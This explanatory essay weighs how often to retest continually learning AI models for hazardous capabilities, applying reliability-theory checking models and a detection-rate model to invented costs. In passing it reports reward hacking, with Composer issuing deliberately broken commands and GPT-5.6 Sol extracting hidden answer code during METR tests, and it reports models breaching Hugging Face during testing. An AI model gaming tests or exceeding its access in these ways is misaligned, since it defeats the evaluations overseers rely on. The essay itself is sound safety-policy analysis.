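# When to retest AI systems that keep learning: weighing the cost of tests against missed threshold crossings

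## Why retesting a learning AI system is a choice between two costly errors

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for hazardous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. When a model proves capable enough, its maker should add stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies define capability levels that require new safeguards, and nine set out when or how often the company will test.

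A test describes a system as it was on the day it was tested. Many AI systems keep changing after release, so a system that passed in March may have a hazardous capability by June. A thorough test every day would catch this, but thorough tests take weeks and cost a lot of money. The maker or a regulator therefore has to decide how much elapsed time or evidence of change justifies a retest. Testing too often spends money and expert time on tests that find nothing new, while testing too rarely can leave a dangerous change unnoticed for months.

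### How a released system gains capability

The most direct route is further training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from user sessions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the model, runs the new version through test suites and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The test suites check for lost quality, not new hazards, and this kind of training can teach a model unexpected behaviour. At one point Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training process discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them.

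A system can also improve through stored memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews the past sessions of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and reorganises their saved notes. Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests.

New tools are a third route. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a search tool that lets the model write code to filter results before reading them. The tool raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding deliberately obscure information online. Better prompting can help too. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal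 coding tests, but cautions that the range is only a rough indication.

Memories, tools and prompts leave the trained model unchanged, so a retesting rule based only on training would miss them. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes that models now improve "sometimes without major new training runs". The four gains above were reported by the makers and their customers, and they concern ordinary work. A sixfold gain in legal drafting may not carry over to weapon design. But a model that is better at finding obscure information is plausibly better at finding dangerous information too, and only retesting can show whether it is.

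### The basic terms

Brake pads make a useful picture. They wear down a little with every drive, and below a certain thickness the car is unsafe.

A *full assessment* is a thorough, expensive test of whether a system has a hazardous capability, including serious efforts to draw that capability out. For the car, a mechanic takes off the wheels and measures the brake pads. A *probe* is a cheap, usually automated test or signal that the maker can check often but that gives only a rough indication of the answer, like listening for a squeal. OpenAI uses automated evaluations to keep up with frequent model updates, and expert-led "deep dives" to confirm that those evaluations measure the right things.

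The *capability threshold* is the level of a hazardous capability at which the maker should add stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold corresponds to the minimum safe thickness of the brake pad. A *crossing* is the moment a system's true capability passes the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. Brake pads tend to reach their limit between inspections. The *detection delay* is the time between a crossing and its discovery.

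A *trigger* is a rule for when the maker must run a full assessment. A *calendar trigger* fires after a fixed time, like a car's annual service. An *event trigger* fires when something measurable happens, such as a car reaching 10,000 miles or an AI model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rising fourfold. Car makers often combine the two and tell the owner to act on whichever comes first. *Trigger sensitivity* is how little evidence or elapsed time sets the trigger off.

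The analogy is imperfect because mechanics know roughly how fast brake pads wear, while nobody has comparable figures for how fast AI capabilities change. Capabilities can rise slowly for months and then jump when a system gets a new tool.

### The two errors and what they cost

At any moment the system either has or has not crossed the threshold, and the maker either runs a full assessment or waits.

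| | Maker runs a full assessment | Maker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **No crossing yet** | Unneeded full assessment: the maker pays for a test that finds no crossing | Correct wait: no cost |
| **Crossing has happened** | Needed full assessment: a good test finds the crossing, and the maker adds safeguards | Undetected crossing: harm builds up until discovery |

An unneeded full assessment takes staff time, computing power and often outside experts, such as biologists or security researchers. It may delay an update that would benefit users. It also takes time away from research, because the people who can run difficult tests are largely the same people who can invent better ones. Testing can also be hazardous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. And if many alarms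 prove false, people may respond more slowly to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

The maker does learn that the system was below the threshold on the day of the test, but that knowledge quickly goes out of date. Direct audits of a model give the strongest signal about dangerous capabilities, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), but they cost the most, disrupt deployment the most and lose their value fastest. At Composer's top pace of a new version every five hours, more than 130 versions could come out during a four-week assessment.

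An undetected crossing costs the maker no money at first, but the system stays in use with safeguards designed for a weaker one. Each further week gives someone more time to misuse it, or gives the system more time to cause damage. The weekly harm may also rise as the capability becomes cheaper to use. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. A capability that only a well-funded group can afford when the crossing happens may be affordable to many people some months later. One response is to leave a safety buffer, so that the alert comes before the system reaches the threshold.

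### What a full assessment costs and how long it takes

No AI company or government institute appears to have published the price of one full assessment of one model. The nearest public estimate is for broader audits, in which outsiders review a company's safety and security practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the most basic level costs $300,000–600,000 and takes between several weeks and a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the deepest audits, with continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. These estimates come "with very high uncertainty". Cottier's figure for thorough and timely capability evaluation, perhaps millions of dollars a year, is also rough.

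Government budgets give a partial picture of staff costs. In 2026, the think tank IFP estimated the costs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. IFP allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI and running evaluations, but gave no price per test. At that rate per employee, a hypothetical team of ten working for four weeks would cost around $270,000. Senior specialists cost more because the government has to compete with industry for them.

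METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so they have no market price. Companies instead provide access and computing credit. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported $71 million in funding commitments, which indicates the scale of a leading evaluator, but that money also pays for research and incident investigations.

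Computing costs are better documented, though mostly for ordinary benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for single runs, from 12 cents for the cheapest run of a scientific coding test to almost $11,000 for the most expensive run of HELM, a broad 2022 test of language models. A run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. One sweep of nine models across nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and running the sweep eight times, enough for statistically credible results, would cost roughly $320,000. Newer models can cost more to test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running one model on one set of puzzle games cost between $19,000 and $26,000.

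Tests of hacking ability are likely to cost even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in these tests. Test material is also expensive. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

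The duration of testing is the best-documented quantity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators get from less than a week to more than 20 business days before release. They had one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were still getting days instead of weeks. These figures cover only outside access, and a company's own testing may run for longer.

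There are no published figures for the cost of delaying an update for a full assessment, or for the value of the research it displaces. There are also no public measurements of the weekly cost of an undetected threshold crossing or of how often crossings occur.

### A sensitive trigger does not make a good test

Trigger sensitivity determines how soon a full assessment happens. The *detection probability*, written *s*, is the chance that a full assessment finds a crossing that has happened. If *s* is low, even frequent assessments can miss a crossing.

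Suppose a system has crossed the threshold, and let *q* be the chance that the trigger fires in a given week. The chance that it fires that week and the resulting full assessment finds the crossing is *q* × *s*. If *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5, that chance is 0.45. Making the trigger so sensitive that it always fires would raise the chance only to 0.5, while keeping *q* at 0.9 and raising *s* to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81.

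A test can run on time and still be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these numbers as robust, so a more sensitive trigger for retesting would have produced the same unclear result earlier. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

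Test settings can have an equally large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same puzzle games in two ways. The model scored 13.3% under the benchmark's official setup, which discarded its private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest parts of its history. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. These games don't test dangerous abilities, but a hacking test with the wrong settings could place a model below a threshold it had already passed.

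Spending more time and money on an assessment can raise its detection probability. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and they tend to find only obvious vulnerabilities. AISI found that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what a model can do. A company could therefore spend less on each full assessment, run it twice as often and find fewer crossings.

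### Three illustrative figures

The real quantities are mostly unknown, so the examples from here on use three invented figures. A full assessment costs $1 million. An undetected crossing costs $10 million a week. The chance of a crossing in any week is 1% if none has happened yet.

The first figure has some support because it matches the middle range of the audit estimates above, but the other two have none. Using them also means assuming that harm builds up evenly and that the risk stays constant, whereas a real crossing might do no damage for a year and then contribute to a catastrophe. The $10 million is best read as an average over such possibilities.

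A 1% weekly chance of a crossing accumulates over time. The probability that a crossing has happened within *n* weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% after four weeks, 23% after half a year and 41% after a year.

Two extreme policies illustrate the tradeoff over one year, assuming a test that never misses a crossing. A maker that runs a full assessment every week spends $52 million on tests that find nothing if no crossing occurs. A maker that runs only one assessment, at the end of the year, spends $1 million on testing. However, averaged over years with and without a crossing, it also goes about 11.5 weeks with a crossing undetected, which costs about $115 million. On these figures, the cheapest testing interval is somewhere between a week and a year.

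## How often to test on a fixed schedule: the checking model from reliability theory

Reliability theory, the mathematical study of equipment breakdowns, has a standard way to find the best interval between those extremes. It applies to equipment whose failures are revealed only by inspection. For example, a safety valve can jam, or a hospital's standby generator can stop working, weeks before anyone needs it.

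Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan published the classic solution in "Optimum Checking Procedures" (1963). In their model, each check costs a fixed amount, *c*₁. After the equipment fails, losses build up at *c*₂ per unit of time until the next check reveals the failure. The goal is to choose checking times that minimize the expected total cost. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, credits Barlow and Hunter with solving the simplest case in 1960.

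The model also applies to an AI system that keeps learning. The hidden failure is a threshold crossing, the check is a full assessment, and a fixed interval between checks is a calendar trigger.

### The best interval when the risk is constant

Let *r* be the chance of a crossing per week, and suppose it never changes. A maker that runs a full assessment every *T* weeks spends *c*₁/*T* a week on testing. A crossing falls, on average, about midway between two assessments, so it goes undetected for about *T*/2 weeks and costs *c*₂*T*/2. The expected weekly cost is therefore roughly

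*c*₁/*T* + *r* *c*₂ *T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, at *c*₁/*T*² = *r* *c*₂/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*₁ / (*r* *c*₂))

In the illustrative case, *c*₁ is $1 million, *c*₂ is $10 million a week and *r* is 0.01, so the best interval is √20, or about 4.5 weeks.

This result is approximate, because a crossing happens only once and is slightly more likely early in an interval than late in it. The exact calculation follows the system until an assessment finds the crossing. Each assessment has a chance of 1 − e^(−*rT*) of being the one that finds it, so the expected number of assessments is 1/(1 − e^(−*rT*)). Multiplying that number by *T* gives the expected time of discovery. The expected time of the crossing itself is 1/*r*, and the difference between the two is the expected delay. The expected total cost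 is

*C*(*T*) = (*c*₁ + *c*₂*T*) / (1 − e^(−*rT*)) − *c*₂/*r*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c*₂(e^(*rT*) − 1) = *r*(*c*₁ + *c*₂*T*). Dividing by *c*₂ and rearranging produces the condition found in the textbook chapter *Inspection Policies*:

e^(*rT*) − 1 − *rT* = *r* *c*₁/*c*₂

The equation has to be solved numerically. With the illustrative figures, the right-hand side is 0.001 and the solution is 4.44 weeks, about five and a half hours less than the square-root formula gives. The two results agree closely whenever *rT* is small, because e^(*rT*) is then almost 1 + *rT* + (*rT*)²/2.

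The table shows the exact formula's results for six intervals. The totals cover the period until the maker finds a crossing, typically about two years, so they are not comparable with costs for a single year.

| Weeks between full assessments | Expected number of assessments | Average detection delay (weeks) | Cost of assessments | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.5 | 0.5 | $100.5 million | $5.0 million | $105.5 million |
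| 2 | 50.5 | 1.0 | $50.5 million | $10.0 million | $60.5 million |
| 4.44 | 23.0 | 2.2 | $23.0 million | $22.4 million | $45.4 million |
| 9 | 11.6 | 4.6 | $11.6 million | $45.7 million | $57.3 million |
| 26 | 4.4 | 13.6 | $4.4 million | $135.6 million | $140.0 million |
| 52 | 2.5 | 28.2 | $2.5 million | $282.4 million | $284.9 million |

At the best interval, the maker spends slightly more on checks than it loses to delay. Munford also shows that the minimum total equals the cost of one check plus the harm done over one whole interval, here $1 million plus $44.4 million.

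The calculation assumes that checks are always accurate, do no damage and take no time. Tests that miss crossings need a different model. The assumption about time is also far from true here. The 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice are four weeks, so a maker on a 4.44-week schedule would start each assessment three days after finishing the last. If the result describes the system as it was on the first day of testing, the four weeks add $40 million of harm per crossing, whatever the interval. Cutting the test from four weeks to two would save $20 million. A maker that already tests every two weeks, or every nine, would save only $12–15 million by moving to the best interval.

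### Why a large error in the harm estimate has a smaller effect

A fourfold error in the harm estimate changes the best interval only twofold. Suppose the harm is really $40 million a week instead of $10 million. If the maker halves its interval, its spending on assessments doubles. The average delay halves, but each week of delay costs four times as much, so the cost of delay also doubles. The two costs are equal again, so the new best interval is about 2.2 weeks. If the harm were $2.5 million a week, the best interval would be about 8.9 weeks.

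The same square root applies to the other two inputs. A fourfold rise in *r* halves the interval, and a fourfold rise in the cost of an assessment doubles it. *Inspection Policies* notes that inventory managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. They weigh the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of storing goods.

Choosing the wrong interval also adds less cost than one might expect. At the best interval, testing and missed crossings cost the same amount. Doubling that interval halves the cost of testing and doubles the cost of missed crossings, so the total rises by about a quarter. In the table, testing every nine weeks costs 26% more than testing every 4.44 weeks.

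This tolerance has limits. If the maker estimates the harm at $100,000 a week when it is actually $10 million, it will choose an interval of about 42 weeks, and its expected total will be about $225 million, five times the minimum. An error of that size is quite possible when there are no public measurements to go by. The square-root rule is useful to a maker that knows the harm to within a factor of about four, but a maker that is unsure whether the harm is thousands or billions of dollars cannot use it to choose between testing yearly and testing daily.

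### When a crossing grows likelier with time

A constant *r* means that an old system is no more likely to cross next week than a new one. Munford considers this reasonable when equipment fails through random accidents, but not when it wears out. A learning AI system could follow either pattern. A new tool can suddenly raise the system's abilities at any age, much like an accident. Steady training is closer to wear, because each update may bring the system nearer to the threshold.

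Barlow, Hunter and Proschan also solved the problem for a changing risk. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the crossing has happened by time *t*, and let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which that probability is growing. If *T*ₖ is the time of the *k*th check, the best schedule satisfies

*T*ₖ₊₁ − *T*ₖ = (*F*(*T*ₖ) − *F*(*T*ₖ₋₁)) / *f*(*T*ₖ) − *c*₁/*c*₂

The recursion comes from comparing what the maker expects to lose and gain by postponing one check by a day. If a crossing has happened since the previous check, the maker finds it a day later and suffers an extra day of harm. If the crossing happens during the added day, the postponed check catches it, and the maker avoids waiting for the next check and paying for it. On the best schedule the expected loss equals the expected gain, and rearranging that equation gives the recursion.

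The time of the first check determines all the others through the recursion. To find it with the 1963 method, the maker starts with the time by which the expected harm from an undetected failure equals the cost of one check, then calculates the gaps between later checks. The maker moves the first check earlier if any gap is longer than the one before it, or later if any gap is negative, and repeats the calculation. This works for a broad class of failure patterns in which the risk never falls with age, and in that class the best gaps never lengthen.

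*Inspection Policies* works through an example in which the failure rate rises in proportion to age. If we treat its unit of time as a day, the average life is about 443 days, and one check costs as much as ten days of undetected failure. The best schedule puts the first check at about day 206 and the next three after gaps of about 102, 85 and 75 days. By the tenth check the gap has shrunk to 53 days. The square-root formula, applied to the average life, gives a check every 94 days. That is too often at the start, when only 3.5% of such machines fail in the first 94 days, and too rarely later.

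Joseph Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* avoids the trial and error with a simpler method. It treats checks as frequent enough to be described by a continuous rate, in checks per week. The gap between checks at any moment is then roughly what the square-root formula gives when the current risk replaces the constant one. If the weekly chance of a crossing rises from 1% to 4% over a year, the gap should shrink from about 4.5 weeks to about 2.2.

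Such shortcuts add very little to the expected cost. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared three of them with the 1963 optimum for equipment with a gradually rising failure rate. The optimum had an expected cost of 95.1, and the worst shortcut, their own extension of Keller's method, had an expected cost of 95.5. They recommended choosing whichever method is easiest to use. For an AI maker, then, the choice of calculation method matters far less than a good estimate of how fast the risk is rising.

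In this model, the risk depends on the system's age, and passing a check does not reset that age. A system that passes its tenth assessment should therefore not go back to the long first gap. A longer gap would make sense if something had lowered the risk, for instance if the maker had stopped training the system.

Munford describes a cautious rule, published by Cyrus Derman in 1961, for a maker that may have no idea how the risk changes. The rule assumes only that the failure will happen before some known date, and it chooses the schedule whose worst possible expected cost is lowest. With the illustrative costs and a one-year limit, it requires 31 assessments. The first comes after 3.2 weeks, each later gap is about 17 hours shorter than the one before, and the last gaps are little more than a day. A maker whose assessments take weeks could not follow this schedule. The rule also assumes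 that a crossing within the year is certain, but nobody knows whether an AI system will cross the threshold in that time.

### Learning the right interval from experience

Laboratories face a similar problem with scales, thermometers and other instruments, whose readings drift without any visible sign. Laboratories rarely know the rate of drift in advance, so they adjust the time between calibrations as results come in. The main international guidance is ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022). ILAC is an association of bodies that accredit laboratories, and OIML is an intergovernmental organisation that deals with measurements used in law.

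In the staircase method, one approach in this guidance, a laboratory lengthens the next calibration interval if an instrument passes and shortens it if the instrument fails. The laboratory might start at 12 months, move to 15 after a pass and drop to 9 after a failure (these numbers are invented). After several rounds the interval settles near a length that suits the instrument, and the laboratory doesn't need to know why the instrument drifts.

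The method depends on failures that are frequent enough to learn from and minor enough to tolerate. A laboratory can readjust a scale that has drifted and put it back into use, so over the years it collects a record of passes and failures, which it can pool with the records of many similar scales. An AI system crosses a given threshold once. Until then every accurate assessment is a pass, so the staircase keeps lengthening the interval until the first failure, which is the event the maker wanted to catch early.

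Suppose a maker starts with a four-week interval and lengthens it by half after every pass. The first five intervals are 4, 6, 9, 13.5 and about 20 weeks. If the system passes all five tests, about a year has gone by and the next interval is 30 weeks. But with a constant 1% weekly risk, the system has a 59% chance of passing all five. The passes are therefore not a good reason to test less often, and the best interval is still 4.44 weeks.

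It is also hard to estimate *r* from a record of passes. If the weekly risk were as high as 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of going a full year without a crossing. At that risk, the best interval would be less than two weeks. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the weekly risk is below 1%, the maker would need about 300 weeks without a crossing, or nearly six years. Few AI systems stay in service that long, and a system that has been retrained for six years may have little in common with the one that passed the first test.

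Scores give more information than pass or fail results. A laboratory can see how far an instrument has drifted while it is still within its limits, and a maker can see whether a system's scores on hazardous tasks are approaching the threshold. If scores rise steadily over three assessments, that is a good reason to shorten the interval, even if the system passed all three. But trends in earlier scores don't help predict sudden changes, such as Claude Opus 4.6's jump on BrowseComp when it got a new search tool.

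The ILAC and OIML guidance also covers intervals counted in hours of use. Time in storage doesn't count toward these intervals, so an instrument comes due quickly only if it is used heavily. An AI maker could similarly count training updates. With a limit of 150 updates, Composer at its top pace would need a full assessment after about a month. But this count would miss gains from new tools and better prompts.

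Official practice in the United States deals with this gap by adding a time limit. The country's standards agency, NIST (2019), lets laboratories recalibrate when outside evaluations or internal controls suggest a significant change, but they must also state a maximum number of years between calibrations and recalibrate at whichever point comes first. NIST does not accept the phrase "calibration as needed." A laboratory that wants to exceed NIST's own limits must support the request with significant statistical and technical analysis. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) explains that a maximum is needed because measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use, and a single calibration gives only a one-time reference.

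Without a record of past crossings, an AI maker can still copy the maximum interval and the burden of proof, but it cannot safely copy the part of the staircase that lengthens the interval after each pass.

### The price implied by an interval

The harm figure, *c*₂, is the most doubtful input, and many people would object to including it at all. An undetected crossing might contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people, and they would say it is wrong to weigh deaths against testing budgets. They would also say that any figure for *c*₂ is made up and makes the answer look more precise than it is.

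A common reply is that a maker cannot avoid the comparison by refusing to name a figure. Every interval is the best one for some level of harm, and the exact condition shows which:

*c*₂ = *r* *c*₁ / (e^(*rT*) − 1 − *rT*)

If an assessment costs $1 million and the weekly risk of a crossing is 1%, testing every 26 weeks is optimal only if an undetected crossing costs about $270,000 a week. That interval is about the same as the six-month limit in Anthropic's testing rule. A crossing would go undetected for 13.6 weeks on average, costing about $3.7 million in total, less than four full assessments. The implied weekly cost falls steeply as the interval grows, from about $12 million for testing every four weeks to $1.1 million for every 13 weeks and $62,000 for once a year.

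The reply is sound, but it does not show what a maker actually believes, because the implied price depends on *r*. If the weekly risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, a 26-week interval would imply harm of about $2.9 million a week, so a maker with a long interval may simply think that crossings are rare. It may also be short of qualified testers. With harm at $10 million a week and a 1% risk, a 26-week interval would be optimal if each assessment really cost $37 million, for example because it kept scarce experts from more valuable work. The implied price is best used to question a schedule, and a maker that tests every six months should be able to say which explanation applies.

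The calculation shows that choosing a test interval commits the maker to a ratio between harm and testing costs. Someone may still object on moral grounds that the people exposed to the harm should set that ratio, rather than the company that pays for the tests.

The complaint about false precision is easier to answer. For emergency equipment such as fire extinguishers, Munford calculates *c*₂, the weekly cost of leaving the equipment broken, as the cost of a disaster divided by the average number of weeks between emergencies, because a broken extinguisher does no harm until there is a fire. By the same method, $10 million a week could stand for a $10 billion catastrophe that an undetected crossing would cause about once in 1,000 weeks. The $270,000 a week implied by a 26-week interval would mean one such catastrophe in about 700 years. Both the cost and the frequency are still guesses, but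 security experts can argue more usefully about how often a capability would lead to disaster than about an abstract weekly cost.

Another approach replaces the price with a limit on risk. Nakagawa (1980) studied a standby generator whose owner checks it often enough that the probability of its having failed when the power goes out stays below a chosen limit. With the illustrative 1% weekly risk, if a maker tests every 26 weeks, the chance that its system has already crossed the threshold averages 12% between one clean assessment and the next. Keeping that average to 5% would require testing about every ten weeks, and keeping it to 1% would require testing every two weeks.

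Regulators may find a ceiling easier to defend in public because it doesn't explicitly put a dollar value on deaths. They still need to estimate *r*, and the ceiling still implies a dollar value for harm. On the illustrative figures, a 5% ceiling leads to the same interval as harm of about $1.8 million a week. Choosing 5% over 1% is also hard to justify without considering how bad the harm would be and how much the extra tests would cost.

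The checking model stops giving usable answers when the possible harm is extreme. At $10 billion of harm a week, the best interval between tests is about one day, and no maker can complete a four-week assessment every day. The model only covers when to test next, but a maker can also stop updating the system, restrict who uses it, or add the stronger safeguards before a test finds a crossing. With harm on that scale, any of these could cost less than waiting for the next result.

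## When the full test can miss a crossing: a 2024 model of dangerous capability testing

An interval of about 4.5 weeks is best only if every full assessment finds any crossing that has happened. Real assessments can miss one, leaving the maker with a clean result that seems to justify its existing safeguards.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that relates the chance of missing a crossing to the quality of the tests at each level of danger.

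### How the model works

The model ranks dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in the examples. On an invented scale for hacking, level 2 might be exploiting a well-known flaw in a practice program, and level 8 might be breaking into a well-defended company network without help. The system has a true level, *y*ₜ, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators run tests for many levels, and their estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which the system passes a test. In the model, a system cannot pass a test above its true level, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because the system may fail tests it is able to pass.

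A function *r*(*y*), which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity, gives the rate at which the tests detect danger around level *y*. The rate is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none. (It is unrelated to trigger sensitivity, and to the weekly crossing risk *r* in the checking model.) The probability that the estimate comes out at or below a given level *ŷ* is

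*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

where the integral runs from *ŷ* up to *y*ₜ.

The estimate can be that low only if every test between *ŷ* and the true level misses. If we divide that range into thin slices of width d*u*, the tests in each slice detect the danger with probability *r*(*u*) d*u*, so they miss it with probability 1 − *r*(*u*) d*u*. Multiplying these miss probabilities over all the slices gives the exponential. The integral is in effect the total amount of testing between the two levels, and each extra unit multiplies the chance of a miss by about 0.37. Replacing *ŷ* with the capability threshold gives the chance that the tests miss a crossing.

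### What happens when testing thins out

In the first simulation, the threshold is at level 5, the system's danger rises by one level per time step, and the detection rate is the same at every level. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak set with a quarter of its detection rate. Rates of 2 per level for the strong set and 0.5 for the weak set reproduce their results.

The strong tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weak tests after 1.5. When the system reaches level 10, the probability that the weak tests have still missed the crossing is just under 0.1 (five levels past the threshold at a rate of 0.5 gives e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08). The estimate also trails the true level by about half a level with the strong tests and two levels with the weak ones, so when the weak tests' average estimate reaches the threshold of 5, the system is at about level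 7.

In the second simulation the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators had no money to build harder tests. The chance that the weak tests miss the crossing can be worked out by hand:

- From level 5 to level 6, the rate is 0.5 over one level, which makes 0.5.
- From level 6 to level 10, the rate is 0.1 over four levels, which makes 0.4.
- The total is 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41.

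The published figure is 0.4. The strong tests miss the crossing with a probability of only about 0.1, because they have an 86% chance of finding it before the system gets past level 6.

The average delay is misleading here. For the weak tests, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 even though the tests have become worse. The average covers only the crossings that evaluators find, and they now tend to find a crossing early or not at all. A maker that judged its tests by how quickly they had found past crossings could also mistake worse tests for better ones.

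Both sets of tests also miss the crossing more than 80% of the time if the threshold lies above the level where testing thins out. If evaluators instead put most of their effort above level 6, strong tests would still find a crossing at level 5, but about one step later. Their estimates would also be far too low as the system approached the threshold, so they would get little warning.

### Building tests over time, and competition

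Evaluators have to build new tests as systems improve, and they rarely have enough money to cover every level. Bova and colleagues find that it is a mistake to build tests only for the level systems seem to have reached. Past estimates tend to be too low, so evaluators aim the new tests too low, and the error grows.

If evaluators build tests only for the threshold, they do not see the system approaching it, and a long run of clean results may lead funders to cut the testing budget. If the threshold is too high, harm may also begin before any test detects danger. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests for the current level and tests for higher ones. Starting late is expensive because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of how fast the danger is rising.

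Another simulation models competition between AI companies. A company gains a lot by releasing first, so spending on new tests falls as systems become more capable. The early tests work well for a while, and the estimates become more accurate. Then the system's capability exceeds what the tests can measure. Just after the system crosses the threshold, the estimate falls far behind its actual capability, and the evaluators will probably never detect the crossing. The accurate early estimates make this failure harder to notice.

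The simulation assumes that competition reduces spending on tests, so it does not show that this happens. Bova and colleagues support the assumption with earlier theoretical work on technology races and with the short time companies give outside evaluators. The one-week testing windows for some Claude models are consistent with the assumption, but a company could give outside evaluators little time and still spend heavily on its own tests.

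### Adding the cost of testing

The model leaves out false positives, the cost of tests and the harm a dangerous system does, so it cannot show how often to test. It is also hard to apply to a real system. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that the detection rates would be difficult to infer from them.

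The checking model can supply the missing costs. Suppose that each full assessment has the same chance *s* of finding a crossing, whatever happened in earlier assessments. Berrade (2011), in *A two-phase inspection policy with imperfect testing*, uses this assumption for equipment with hidden failures, and it means that finding a failure takes 1/*s* inspections on average. The first inspection comes about *T*/2 weeks after the crossing, and each further one adds *T* weeks. The average delay is therefore

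*T*/2 + (1/*s* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2)

If *s* is 0.5, the delay is 1.5 intervals, three times as long as with a perfect test. The expected weekly cost becomes *c*₁/*T* + *r* *c*₂ *T*(1/*s* − 1/2), and it is smallest at roughly

*T* = √(*c*₁ / (*r* *c*₂ (1/*s* − 1/2)))

With a perfect test, this is the square-root formula from the checking model. With the illustrative figures, lowering *s* to 0.5 shortens the best interval from about 4.5 weeks to √6.67, or about 2.6 weeks.

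| Detection probability | Best interval (weeks) | Average detection delay (weeks) | Expected total cost until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 2.2 | $45 million |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.5 | $50 million |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | $79 million |
| 25% | 1.7 | 5.9 | $122 million |
| 10% | 1.0 | 9.8 | $204 million |

Testing more often makes up for only a small part of the loss from a poor test. If *s* is 0.5 and the maker tests every 4.5 weeks, it can expect to pay about $91 million. Switching to the best interval would save about $12 million, while raising *s* to 0.9 on the 4.5-week schedule would save about $41 million.

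The formula also gives the most a maker should pay for a better test. At the best interval, the expected cost depends on *c*₁ multiplied by (1/*s* − 1/2). Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the second factor from 1.5 to 0.61, so the better test is worth buying if it costs less than about 2.5 times as much as the cheaper one. If its price is near that limit, the maker should run it less often than the cheaper test.

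With four-week assessments, an interval of 2.6 weeks would also require two teams whose work overlaps. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss failures, and it allows the risk to change with age. Berrade's model also includes false alarms, which cost 50 times as much as an inspection in the worked examples. In AI testing, a false alarm would lead the maker to restrict a system that had not crossed the threshold.

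### When every test has the same blind spot

The formula fails if successive assessments tend to miss a crossing for the same reason. If *s* is 0.5 and the misses are independent, the chance that five assessments all miss a crossing is about 3%. If the test can never detect half of all crossings, that chance is 50%, even after a hundred assessments.

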